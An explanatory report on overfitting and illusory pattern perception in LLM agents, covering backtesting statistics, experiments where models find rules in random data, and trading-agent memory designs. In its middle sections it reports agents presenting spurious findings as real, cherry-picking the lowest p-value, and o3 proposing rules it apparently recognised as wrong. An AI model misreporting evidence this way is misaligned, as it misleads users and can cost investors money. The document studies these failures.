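# Spurious patterns and overfitting in AI agents that act on noisy data

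## Signals, noise and agents that act on data

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that supplies it with data, runs programs at its request and carries out actions such as placing an order. Companies and researchers now use agents to pick investments, analyse datasets and search for trading strategies. In much of this work, outcomes depend mostly on chance, so an agent can find a meaningless pattern and act on it. One form of this problem is overfitting, in which a rule matches chance features of the data it came from and fails on new data. Quantitative finance, which uses statistical rules to choose trades, has struggled with overfitting for decades because its practitioners test large numbers of strategies on the same limited historical data.

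### The parts of an agent

*DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on engineering analysis, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model inside the loop takes in a text, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one token according to those probabilities, and repeats. The text it takes in is called the context window and has a limited length. Between calls, the model keeps only its weights, the numbers set during training. *Phronix* (2026) explains that memory therefore has to come from the harness, the program that surrounds the model and selects what goes into the context at each step.

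The harness also offers the model tools, meaning programs that it can call. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts anything from a calculator to a full desktop computer as a tool. A trading agent might have a price feed, a program for testing strategies on past prices and a connection to a broker. Stored memory is a database outside the model that holds notes and past cases. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, writes a single step of the loop as

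$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $I$ the standing instructions, $o_t$ the current observation, $m_t$ whatever the memory search returned, and $\pi_\theta$ the model with its weights $\theta$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the action is a random draw, so an agent may buy on one run and hold on the next with identical data. The choice also depends on which past cases the memory search happened to return.

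Trading agents follow the same loop. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides it into perception (turning prices, news and charts into a description of the market), memory, reasoning and execution. In September 2026 the retail broker Robinhood opened trading agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). A customer can have the agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. Requiring the agent to ask before each trade is optional, so it can trade on a mistaken pattern without a person approving the trade.

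### What makes a domain noisy

A noisy domain is one where chance explains far more of each outcome than anything the agent can know beforehand. "Chance" here includes events whose causes nobody could have measured in time.

School grades are a good example, because researchers have tried hard to predict them. In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used 12,942 survey answers about each child, collected from birth to age nine, to predict the child's grades at fifteen. They had data on 2,121 children to learn from. The best entry reached an R² of 0.19 on children whose grades the entrants had not seen. (R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for; zero is no better than guessing the average, and one is perfect.) Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, then interviewed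 40 of the families to find out why the predictions fell short. One boy, Charles, had a predicted average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. The survey data ended at age nine, so it could not have shown that in the term that counted he was attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.

Lundberg and colleagues split the error of any prediction into two parts:

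$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X)-E(Y \mid X))^2\big]$$

The left side is the average squared gap between the outcome $Y$ and the prediction $\hat f(X)$ from the data $X$. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which no method can remove because people with identical data still have different outcomes. The last term is learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for people with the same data. In a noisy domain, most of the error is irreducible. An agent that keeps adjusting its rule to explain every past outcome is trying to shrink the irreducible error, but it adds learning error instead.

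Markets are noisier than school grades. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026) describes the ratio of signal to noise in daily returns as exceptionally low. If rises and falls are equally common, a forecaster who calls the direction of a share correctly on 52% of days has an R² of 0.04 squared, or 0.16%, which is less than a hundredth of the figure for grades. Competition probably explains part of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of AI in investing, cites evidence that the returns to published predictors fall after publication, which fits both overfitting in the original research and traders using up a real signal.

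A low measured R² doesn't prove that there is no signal, though. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that with finite data and many variables, even the best methods fail to recover the whole signal, so standard tests on new data understate the true predictability. Noise can hide real patterns, and it also often produces spurious ones.

### How people judge a strategy

A backtest simulates a strategy on historical data. A program steps through the past, applies the strategy's rule at each date and adds up the gains and losses that would have followed. This test is weak because whoever designed the rule has usually seen the same history. The usual safeguard is held-out data, which the designer keeps out of the search for a rule and uses only to judge the result. In markets, the held-out data should also come from a later period than the data used in the search, because an investor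 can learn only from the past. Xia and colleagues found a reported chronological split for 50 of the 80 trading-agent systems they examined.

The most common score for a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what cash earns) divided by the standard deviation of returns. A strategy that averages 6% a year above cash, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. To judge whether that could be luck, researchers use the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the strategy had no edge. They conventionally want a p-value below 5%, which corresponds to a t-statistic (the average divided by its standard error) of about 2.

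A profitable record may still contain no skill. Analysts separate market exposure, or beta, from selection skill, or alpha, by fitting

$$r_p - r_f = \alpha + \beta\,(r_m - r_f) + \varepsilon$$

where $r_p$ is the strategy's return, $r_f$ the risk-free rate, $r_m$ the market's return and $\varepsilon$ noise. If the market beats cash by 15% and an agent with a beta of 1.2 beats it by 18%, exposure explains the whole gain and alpha is zero. The answer depends on the model: other known factors, such as company size, can take the market's place or join it, and whatever return they explain comes out of alpha too. Hit rates have the same flaw. If shares rise on 54% of days, a program that always predicts "up" is right 54% of the time. Zhu and Cai found no public evidence, up to August 2026, that any general AI method earns lasting alpha after costs. They are careful to add that private firms may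 hold better evidence than they publish.

### How much evidence a weak edge needs

Suppose somebody wants to tell the 52% forecaster from a coin, with a 5% chance of being fooled by the coin and an 80% chance of recognising the forecaster. Over $n$ independent bets a coin's share of correct calls has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The gap of two percentage points has to cover 1.96 of these standard deviations to pass a two-sided 5% test, and another 0.84 to pass it four times in five. Hence

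$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times 0.5}{0.02}\right)^2 = 4{,}900$$

At one bet per trading day, that takes over nineteen years. A 55% forecaster would need only about 780 bets, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the edge. After one year of 250 bets, the test is nearly useless, because guessing by flipping a fair coin would get 130 or more right in about 28% of years.

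The Sharpe ratio leads to the same place. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, point out that the t-statistic is simply the ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of periods. With an annual ratio and $T$ years,

$$t \approx SR \times \sqrt{T}$$

A true ratio of 0.6 therefore needs $(2/0.6)^2$, or about eleven years, before the expected t-statistic reaches 2. Even then, the measured value falls below 2 by chance about half the time, and an 80% chance of passing takes nearly 22 years. The same calculation applies to a 52% forecaster who stakes the same sum daily at even odds. The forecaster's ratio is about 0.04 per bet, which multiplied by the square root of 252 trading days gives 0.63 a year.

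*Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) gives one to ten years as the common length of a backtest, with noise in the daily Sharpe ratio of about 0.06 for one year of data and 0.02 for ten. In annual terms, the noise is about 1.0 for one year and 0.3 for ten. A strategy with no edge therefore shows a one-year Sharpe ratio above 1 about one time in six, even if it wasn't picked as the best of several.

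Some strategies can get enough data by making more bets per day, but bets on a hundred shares on one day are not a hundred independent bets, since shares tend to rise and fall together. If the outcomes have an average correlation of 0.3, a hundred bets carry about as much information as three independent ones. Dependence over time causes a similar problem. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that the common practice of multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by $\sqrt{12}$ to get an annual one is not valid in general.

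A small p-value also says less than many readers think. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list among the standard errors the habit of reading it as the probability that a strategy works. Imagine 1,000 strategies, of which 100 have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and 900 have no edge. After one year about 9 of the real ones and 22 of the empty ones would show a profit with a p-value below 5%, so some 70% of the "significant" profits would be luck. After 22 years the real ones would outnumber the empty ones by 80 to 22. The p-value threshold is the same in both cases. (All this assumes that nobody reports only the winner of a long search, which makes matters a good deal worse.)

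### Four different failures

A hallucination, strictly, is a false statement of fact, though people often use the word for any bad output from a language model. For example, an agent might write that a retailer raised its dividend in March when it actually cut it. Anyone with the company's filing can catch the error.

An unsupported inference, also called spurious reasoning, is a conclusion stronger than the available evidence supports, even if every stated fact is true. Suppose an agent correctly notes that a retailer's shares rose in the week after each of its last four earnings reports, and concludes that they will rise after the next. If shares were equally likely to rise or fall after each report, the chance of four rises in a row would be one in sixteen, and about 31 out of 500 companies would have the same record.

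An overfit heuristic is a rule that fits chance patterns in the data it was derived from and fails on new data. Suppose an agent tunes a trading rule on five years of prices and ends up buying when the 17-day average price crosses above the 43-day average, except on Mondays. The backtest has a Sharpe ratio of 1.8, but the rule earns nothing over the next two years. If the agent says the backtest result may well be luck, it avoids an unsupported inference, but the rule is still overfit.

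Look-ahead leakage occurs when information from after the decision date reaches an agent through its training, its data or a wrongly computed input variable. For example, an agent in a simulated January 2020 might sell airline shares and buy shares in a video-conferencing company because its model was trained on text written after the pandemic began. Holding out data from 2020 for testing doesn't help, because the leak affects that data too. Information can also leak through memory. Xia and colleagues describe agents retrieving notes on a past episode that mention news from after the simulated date. They suggest an embargo, under which the database withholds each outcome until the date it became observable.

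### From a pattern to a trade

An agent that checks one share every morning can turn a weak or empty signal into a trade in five steps. First, it reads the recent prices and reports that the share recovered after six of its last eight two-day falls. It then searches its stored memory for similar cases and generalises from the few it finds. Next, it backtests several versions of the idea and selects the rule with the best result. It states a conclusion, perhaps that a rebound is likely. Finally, it sends an order to the broker.

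Any step along this path can lose the uncertainty in the data. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in eight flips about one time in seven, and a reader who sees the count can work that out. But each step takes the text of the earlier steps as its input. If a summary replaces "six of eight" with "tends to recover", the harness no longer gives the model the count, so the model can't weigh it.

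An agent that acts on a pattern must also gain more than it spends on acting. Küçükoğlu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?*, warns that a detectable pattern is not necessarily an investable signal. Suppose a real pattern lets an agent predict a share's direction correctly 52% of the time, and the share moves 1% up or down each day. The average gain is then 0.04% per trade before costs. If buying and selling costs 0.05%, the agent loses money on average, even though the pattern is real.

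## Seeing patterns in random data

Before an agent trades on data, it reports a pattern in them. Researchers have tested whether language models report patterns in data that contain none, mostly by adapting psychology experiments first run on people. The models often report patterns anyway, but how often depends heavily on the wording of the question. In some tests, the answer scored as a mistake is defensible.

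### The same illusion in people

In psychology, illusory pattern perception is the tendency to find meaningful relationships in random or unrelated events. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reviews its main forms. In illusory correlation, people who read about a large group and a small one associate rare behaviour, usually bad, with the small group, even if both groups misbehave at the same rate. People may also link two things just because both are common. Investors make similar mistakes when they associate bad news with small firms or see a trend in noise.

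Another form is the illusion of causality. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, describe the standard test for it. A participant sees between 20 and 100 patients, some of whom took a pill and some of whom recovered, and then rates the pill from 0 (useless) to 100 (totally effective). Suppose 40 of 100 patients recover with the pill and 40 of 100 recover without it. The evidence for an effect is the difference between the two rates:

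$$P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{pill}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no pill}) = 0.40 - 0.40 = 0$$

Many people still rate the pill above zero because they think of the patients who took it and got better. They may do so even when they know of no way the pill could work.

Carro and colleagues gave 1,000 cases of this kind to three models from 2024. The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini's rating was zero in about a fifth of cases, while GPT-4o mini's was never zero. Invented names such as "Glimber medicine" didn't lower the ratings, so knowledge of real drugs can't explain the results.

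The scale probably explains part of the result. The correct answer is the lowest point on it, so any uncertainty raises the average. A low positive rating can be reasonable in the smallest cases. If 4 of 10 patients recover in each group, the difference has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so a useful drug could easily show no effect. But the instructions defined 50 as "quite effective", and a rating of 76 is far higher than this uncertainty justifies.

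### Rules for random numbers

In 1620 the philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that human understanding is "prone to suppose the existence of more order and regularity" than it finds, and called this an idol of the tribe. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) looked for the same tendency in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

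The researchers prepared 724 series of whole numbers. Some followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time. Others followed a rule except for one number that was off by one. Another 100 rose by random amounts, and 100 consisted of random draws between 1 and 99. The researchers gave each model five numbers from a series and asked it to explain the regularity in one sentence. o3 then judged all 3,620 explanations. An explanation counted as a success if it fitted the five numbers, and the answer "random" also counted for series without a clean rule.

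All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. On the random series, the average success rate was 26.8%, ranging from 0% for Llama and 8% for GPT-4.1 to 52% for o3. In one failure, o3 explained the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 by reversing the digits of each number and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. The first step works, since 45 plus 29 is 74, but the second gives 47 minus 29, which is 18 instead of 24. Other explanations from o3 and o4-mini used atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

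Ishikawa and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a model could answer that the series was random if it found no significant regularity. Average success on the random series rose to 78%. GPT-4.1 went from 8% to 83%, Llama from 0% to 86%, o4-mini from 43% to 97% and o3 from 52% to 94%. Only Gemini didn't improve, going from 31% to 30%.

A request for "the regularity" presupposes that there is one. Four of the models mostly answered "random" for the random series once the question allowed it, so the first result largely measures how models respond to a false premise. Their success on the regular series stayed as high as before, so they weren't simply answering "random" to everything.

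Wording doesn't explain all of it. Even with the new sentence, the models gave a wrong rule for 22% of random series on average. Gemini did so for 70%, and the other four averaged 10%. Series that were nearly regular caused more trouble than noise did. o3 once gave the rule "add eight" for the series 1, 9, 17, 25, 32, although the last number breaks it. Under the new wording, the models succeeded on an average of only 54% of arithmetic series with one altered number. If this carries over to prices, a chart that almost follows a rule may mislead an agent more than one that is plainly erratic.

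As the judge, o3 also had to mark its own work, and it accepted only 52 of its 100 original answers on random series. Of those 52, 28 were the answer "random", so it accepted at most 24 of the 72 rules it had proposed. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 put forward rules even where it recognised them as incorrect. But the judging prompt also stated how the researchers had generated the series, so o3 had information as a judge that it lacked when it answered. The result supports a more modest conclusion, which is still useful: a separate call that only has to check a rule can catch many false patterns. (In a trial on 21 explanations, o3 agreed with the researchers on whether an explanation was acceptable in 20.)

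The success rates are also generous, because a rule only had to fit the numbers shown. For 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 described two interleaved series, one falling by 27 and the other rising by 24. This fits all five numbers and counted as a success, but the rule is overfit because it has four adjustable values (two starting points and two steps) for five data points. It predicts that the next number is 72, which a random draw between 1 and 99 would match one time in 99.

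### Two companies with the same share of good news

Mai and colleagues tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and compared them with about 100 people on each of three tasks. They define illusory pattern perception as a difference:

$$IPP = E_M(S,r) - E_{\text{evid}}(S,r)$$

Here $S$ is the evidence, $r$ a possible relationship, $E_M$ the strength of that relationship as respondent $M$ perceives it, and $E_{\text{evid}}$ the strength that the evidence supports. A positive score means the respondent perceives a stronger relationship than the evidence supports. Nobody can observe perceived strength directly, so the researchers measured how far each answer was from one they considered neutral.

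In the community task, respondents read 39 statements about two groups of animals and chose a teammate from one of them. The larger group had 18 good and 8 bad deeds, and the smaller one had 9 good and 4 bad. The investment task worked the same way, with 16 good and 8 bad reports about one company and 8 good and 4 bad about another. Since the proportion of good to bad was the same for both sides in each task, Mai and colleagues treated a 50% chance of choosing either side as neutral.

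The conspiracy task had two short stories. In one, a coworker exchanges many emails with the boss the day before the reader hears that a promotion has fallen through. In the other, the families of three construction-company owners stay at the same guest house, and later all three companies raise their prices. Respondents rated how connected the events might be from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain" and counted as neutral.

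| Respondent | Chose the smaller animal group | Chose the less-covered company | Average connection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
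| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |

Every model favoured the larger animal group more strongly than people did. The investment results varied more. GPT-5.2 and Llama 8B were close to 50%, and Gemma more often chose the company with less coverage. In the conspiracy task, all the models except the distilled DeepSeek gave higher ratings than people did. Newer OpenAI models weren't consistently better. Of the four, GPT-5.2 came closest to an even choice between companies but also gave the highest connection rating.

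### Whether the neutral answer is right

The 50% baseline treats a preference for the company with more coverage as an error. Yet an investor can have a good reason for it. Suppose that, before reading anything, the investor considers every possible share of good reports equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After $g$ good reports out of $n$, the best estimate of the company's underlying share is $(g+1)/(n+2)$. For the two companies this gives

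$$\frac{16+1}{24+2} = 0.654 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{8+1}{12+2} = 0.643$$

The company with more coverage gets a slightly higher estimate because the additional evidence moves it further from the starting value of one half. Its estimate is also more certain, with a standard deviation of 0.09 compared with 0.12. The estimates for the animal groups are 0.679 and 0.667.

GPT-3.5 chose the larger option in 94 of 100 runs of the investment task. That alone doesn't show a mistake, because someone who always picks the higher estimate would choose the larger option every time. The better choice depends on the prior. An investor who expects well over two thirds of a typical company's reports to be good should prefer the company with less coverage. But no prior makes an even split the only rational choice, since someone who finds the two options equally good may pick the same one every time.

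In a control, Mai and colleagues gave the larger side a slightly worse record (14 good and 8 bad reports) than the smaller side (8 good and 4 bad). GPT-4o still chose the smaller company only 35% of the time, and GPT-5.2 only 41%. Across four models and both tasks, the rate of choosing the smaller side was significantly below 50% in seven of eight results. Favoring the larger company is an error under a uniform prior, which gives it an estimated 0.625 chance of a good report, against 0.643 for the smaller.

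However, a more sceptical investor, who starts with the equivalent of five good and five bad reports, gets 0.594 for the larger company and 0.591 for the smaller, and so could prefer the larger. The same prior also reverses the order of the animal groups. The control is therefore evidence that models overweight the number of reports, but it isn't conclusive. In another control, where both sides had equal numbers of reports, the models favoured the better record in seven of eight cases, so they can use proportions when quantity doesn't interfere.

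The neutral point of the conspiracy task is also open to doubt. When three competitors stay in the same place and then all raise their prices, it is natural to suspect collusion, so a rating above 4 isn't obviously wrong. Comparing the models with people avoids some of this difficulty because both answered the same question. The models' average rating was about one point higher (5.37 against 4.34), but people may have been too cautious.

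Another control does not use the baseline. The researchers rewrote the stories so that the timing was evidence against a connection, or so that records directly showed one. GPT-5.2's average rating was 2.55 with the contrary evidence, 6.24 for the original ambiguous stories and 6.98 with the direct evidence. Its rating of the ambiguous stories was thus 83% of the way from contrary evidence to direct evidence. The figure was 80% for GPT-4o, 83% for Llama 8B and 47% for Qwen. Three of the four models therefore rated a suggestive coincidence almost as highly as a documented connection. This is the study's most robust finding, because it holds whatever the correct rating of the original stories is. GPT-5.2 also averaged 6.17 when Mai and colleagues extended the set to ten stories.

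In the investment task, 45% of the patterns that the researchers identified in Llama 8B's written explanations consisted of adding up positive points. An explanation that lists the good reports and omits the bad ones is a weak argument, even if the choice is defensible.

### Features inside the models

Mai and colleagues looked for a mechanism by examining the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Researchers can label a feature by looking at the words that activate it.

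They ran each task with and without a reminder in the prompt. In the two choice tasks, the reminder was to compare proportions and ignore totals. In the conspiracy task, it was to consider other explanations and acknowledge uncertainty. With the reminder, features for bad behaviour became 9% to 17% more active in the community task. In the conspiracy task, features for analysis became more active and features for the details of the story became less active.

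The researchers then tried to produce the same change without the reminder. They took the ten features whose activity had changed most and added a small multiple of that change to the model's internal activity as it wrote its answer, a technique known as steering. This raised how often Llama chose the smaller animal group from 17% to 35% and lowered its average connection rating from 5.94 to 4.48.

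The explanation is less specific than it looks. In the study's control experiments, steering Llama with ten randomly chosen features raised the choice of the smaller group to 29%, two thirds of the full effect, and lowered the connection rating to 5.31, 43% of the full effect. A random direction of the same size did almost nothing. The reminder probably changes the model's activity in many places at once, so the labelled features can't be the whole mechanism. In the choice tasks, steering also acts like an instruction to ignore totals, moving answers towards 50% whether or not 50% is right.

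### What longer reasoning does

More reasoning helped in some of these experiments. On random number series, o3 succeeded more than six times as often as GPT-4.1 under the original wording. When Mai and colleagues told models to think step by step, their answers in the community and conspiracy tasks moved partway towards people's answers.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found a task in which longer reasoning could make models' predictions worse. They described the habits of 500 students from a public dataset, including hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level, to nine reasoning models and asked the models to predict each student's grade from 0 to 10. They also varied how long the models reasoned.

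In the real data, grades had a correlation of 0.73 with study hours and −0.10 with sleep. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with study hours and 0.30 with sleep. With the largest reasoning budget, the figures were 0.22 and 0.57. The predictions had moved from a fairly sound assumption, that study matters most, towards a plausible but false one, that well-rested students get better grades. Their correlation with the real grades fell from 0.30 to 0.14.

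Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini got consistently worse as the researchers raised the reasoning budget, but Qwen3-32B improved, and the other five models showed partial, noisy or flat trends. When the models decided for themselves how long to reason, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

Adding examples to the prompt largely removed the problem. When the prompt included 16 other students with their grades, the correlation between Opus 4's predictions and the real grades was 0.64 without extended reasoning and 0.62 with the most reasoning. The correlation between its predictions and sleep stayed close to zero. Reasoning may have helped with number series because the model could check a proposed rule against the five numbers it was given. With no grades in the prompt, it has nothing to check its assumptions against, so further reasoning can only elaborate them.

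Gema and colleagues found that the models looked through the examples for the students most like the one in question. That works well in this dataset, where study hours alone account for about half of the variation in grades (the correlation is 0.73, which squared is 0.53). In noisier data, such as the grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, the outcome of the most similar case is mostly due to chance.

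### Agents that analyse noise

An agent that can run statistical tests can still mistake a coincidence for a real pattern. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behaviours, all random noise, and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether the data held any interesting patterns. The agent reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. When Kucharski asked whether this was robust after so many comparisons, the agent counted about 25 tests, corrected for them and withdrew the finding.

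A new session with the same data produced different findings. This time the agent found that women had twice as many leisure activities as men, with a p-value of 0.0001. It also found that more screen time went with more walking among professionals but with less among the unemployed. It supplied an explanation for each result. The same challenge might not have removed the difference between women and men, because its p-value is only 0.0025 even when multiplied by 25.

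Free text gives an agent even more room for interpretation. In a second test, described in *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, Kucharski asked Microsoft's Copilot how people in the United States and Britain differed in expressing emotions. The 2,000 "US" responses were exact copies of the 2,000 "UK" ones, according to the news site The Decoder, but Copilot still described differences in tone, intensity and wording.

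When Frailey (2026) ran a similar test, Claude noticed the duplicates. Frailey then had Claude generate 1,000 distinct responses and randomly assigned them to five numbered countries. This time Claude reported "real but moderate" differences between the countries. National stereotypes could have shaped Copilot's answer, but they can't explain Claude's, because the countries had no names.

These are single trials, so they can't show how often agents make such mistakes. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with OpenAI's Codex agent and the model GPT-5.2-Codex. They took eleven published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. The agent analysed each shuffled dataset 100 times, with small changes such as different column names, and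 answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

Sometimes the agent gave a strong yes even though shuffling the data had left no relationship to find. In those cases it had either misunderstood statistical significance or run several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was didn't help much. A supervising agent estimated how often repeating each analysis would give a more positive answer, but on the shuffled data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual results.

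The agent could still tell signal from noise in the clearer cases. For five of the eleven datasets, its answers on the real data were positive on average and overlapped little with its answers on the shuffled version. For another five, it leaned towards no on the real data. The newest models named in any of these noise tests are GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its Codex version, so error rates may differ for models from late 2026.

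A test of false patterns needs some cases with a real pattern, because a model could pass a test that contained only random data by always answering "random". *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark for agents that check scientific data and analyses, also penalises agents for rejecting sound data. Agents earned a perfect score in only 60.8% of evaluations at the first of its three levels.

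## How resemblance to past cases becomes an action

An agent with stored memory can look up similar past cases before it acts on a pattern. This often helps in tasks with clear right answers, because what worked last time usually works again. In a noisy domain, though, an agent that copies a past case may be repeating something that worked only by chance. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how closely agents follow the cases they retrieve, and we can calculate how closely they should follow them.

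### One trading decision, step by step

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FinMem*, describe a trading agent of the same name that works in a typical way. It first encodes the present case. An embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called a vector, processes a query such as whether to trade Tesla on 24 January 2023. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness compares the query's vector $a$ with the vector $b$ of each stored memory by cosine similarity:

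$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies the two texts' vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It measures how alike the texts are, not whether the events they describe have the same causes. Reports of two profit warnings can score high even if a strike caused one warning and falling demand caused the other. FinMem's query also includes a description of the agent's trading persona, so that description affects the match.

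FinMem then ranks the memories by the sum of this similarity score, a recency score and an importance score. The recency score is $e^{-d/Q}$, where $d$ is the memory's age in days and $Q$ is 14 for daily news, 90 for quarterly reports and 365 for annual reports. A two-week-old news item scores 0.37, and an annual report of the same age scores 0.96. The importance score starts at 40, 60 or 80 points, drawn at random with high values more likely for annual reports, and then decays. If two news items are equally old, this random draw therefore affects which one the model reads.

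The harness puts the top few memories of each type into the prompt, along with recent returns. The model answers "buy", "sell" or "hold", gives a reason and lists the memories that most influenced the decision. A company's name in the prompt can also lead the model to draw on training data about what later happened to the company. FinMem stores its reflections on recent decisions and returns among the longest-lasting memories. A memory that the system identifies as pivotal for investment success gains five importance points. FinMem deletes memories that fall below five points, so credit for a profitable trade helps keep a memory from being deleted.

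FinMem goes through a training phase of six months to a year before it trades. During training, the model is shown whether the price rose or fell the next day, and it writes an explanation that connects the move to the memories it retrieved. Most daily moves in a single share have no cause that an agent could find in the news. The model has to explain these moves anyway, and its explanations guide later trades.

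Newer agents work in much the same way. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that stores each past trade as a vector representing the state of the market, with its outcome and a written reflection.

### Similar cases, similar answers

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared four policies for adding an agent's own work to its memory. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks on a network of connected devices. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right and, in brackets, the final number of stored records.

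| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed memory) | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Work that matched the known answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

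Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. For the third, the difference was only three tasks out of 1,200. Storing everything can hurt because an agent uses its stored answers as models for later ones. If the hospital agent stores every answer and gets 13% of them right, 87% of the new examples are wrong.

Xiong and colleagues call the underlying habit experience-following: when the current task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output closely resembles the retrieved output. They measured this by plotting running averages of input similarity and output similarity, which rose together. That is weak evidence on its own. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, and two running averages can drift upwards together as the memory fills. (Swapping the retrieved case while keeping the task the same would be a cleaner test.)

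Their evidence that errors spread is stronger. For the driving agent, they ran each policy again with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own paths with the true ones. Performance improved at once. When the agent stored everything, or whatever a language model approved, the gap between the two versions widened during the run. In another trial, they added random noise to the paths in the initial memory. Performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the agent stored nothing new.

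The driving agent showed similar trends when it ran on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. All three models are much older than the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at ignoring a bad example.

### Rules that return after deletion

Many agents also store lessons, such as a rule or a summary that the model infers from its records. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026), Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe how a wrong lesson can outlive its own deletion. They call the process error reproduction:

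$$\text{stored rule} \rightarrow \text{actions} \rightarrow \text{record of the actions} \rightarrow \text{new rule}$$

Suppose a trading agent stores the rule "buy after a two-day fall". It buys after every such fall, and about half of the purchases make money even if the rule is worthless. Its developer notices the rule and deletes it, but the log still contains dozens of purchases after two-day falls, many marked as successes. When the agent next searches the log for features that successful trades share, it finds the two-day falls and stores the rule again.

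Wang and colleagues propose an agent that stores what it did and how each task ended. For a new task, it retrieves up to five similar records and either uses them directly or has the model write guidance from them. The guidance can be a pattern of actions to imitate, a broader plan, or a warning based on failures. A selection rule picks among these options according to how well each did on similar tasks. When the task ends, the agent discards the guidance and keeps only the records.

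They tested this design with three models (Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B) on household tasks in a text game, online shopping and simple science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, the agents tried new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, the success rate was 59.9% for agents that discarded their guidance, compared with 53.5% for agents that used raw records alone, 49.0% for those that used stored lessons and 49.3% for those that used both. The agents that discarded their guidance also needed the fewest model calls on average.

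These designs differ in more than storage, since only the discarding agent had the selection rule. In a narrower comparison, both versions wrote guidance for the current task, but one discarded it afterward and the other stored it for later. Discarding gave a higher success rate in all four settings. Llama succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks with discarding and 26.7% with storing, and on 46.3% and 34.0% of shopping tasks. The differences were smaller for Qwen, at 96.0% and 92.7% on household tasks and 54.0% and 47.3% on shopping.

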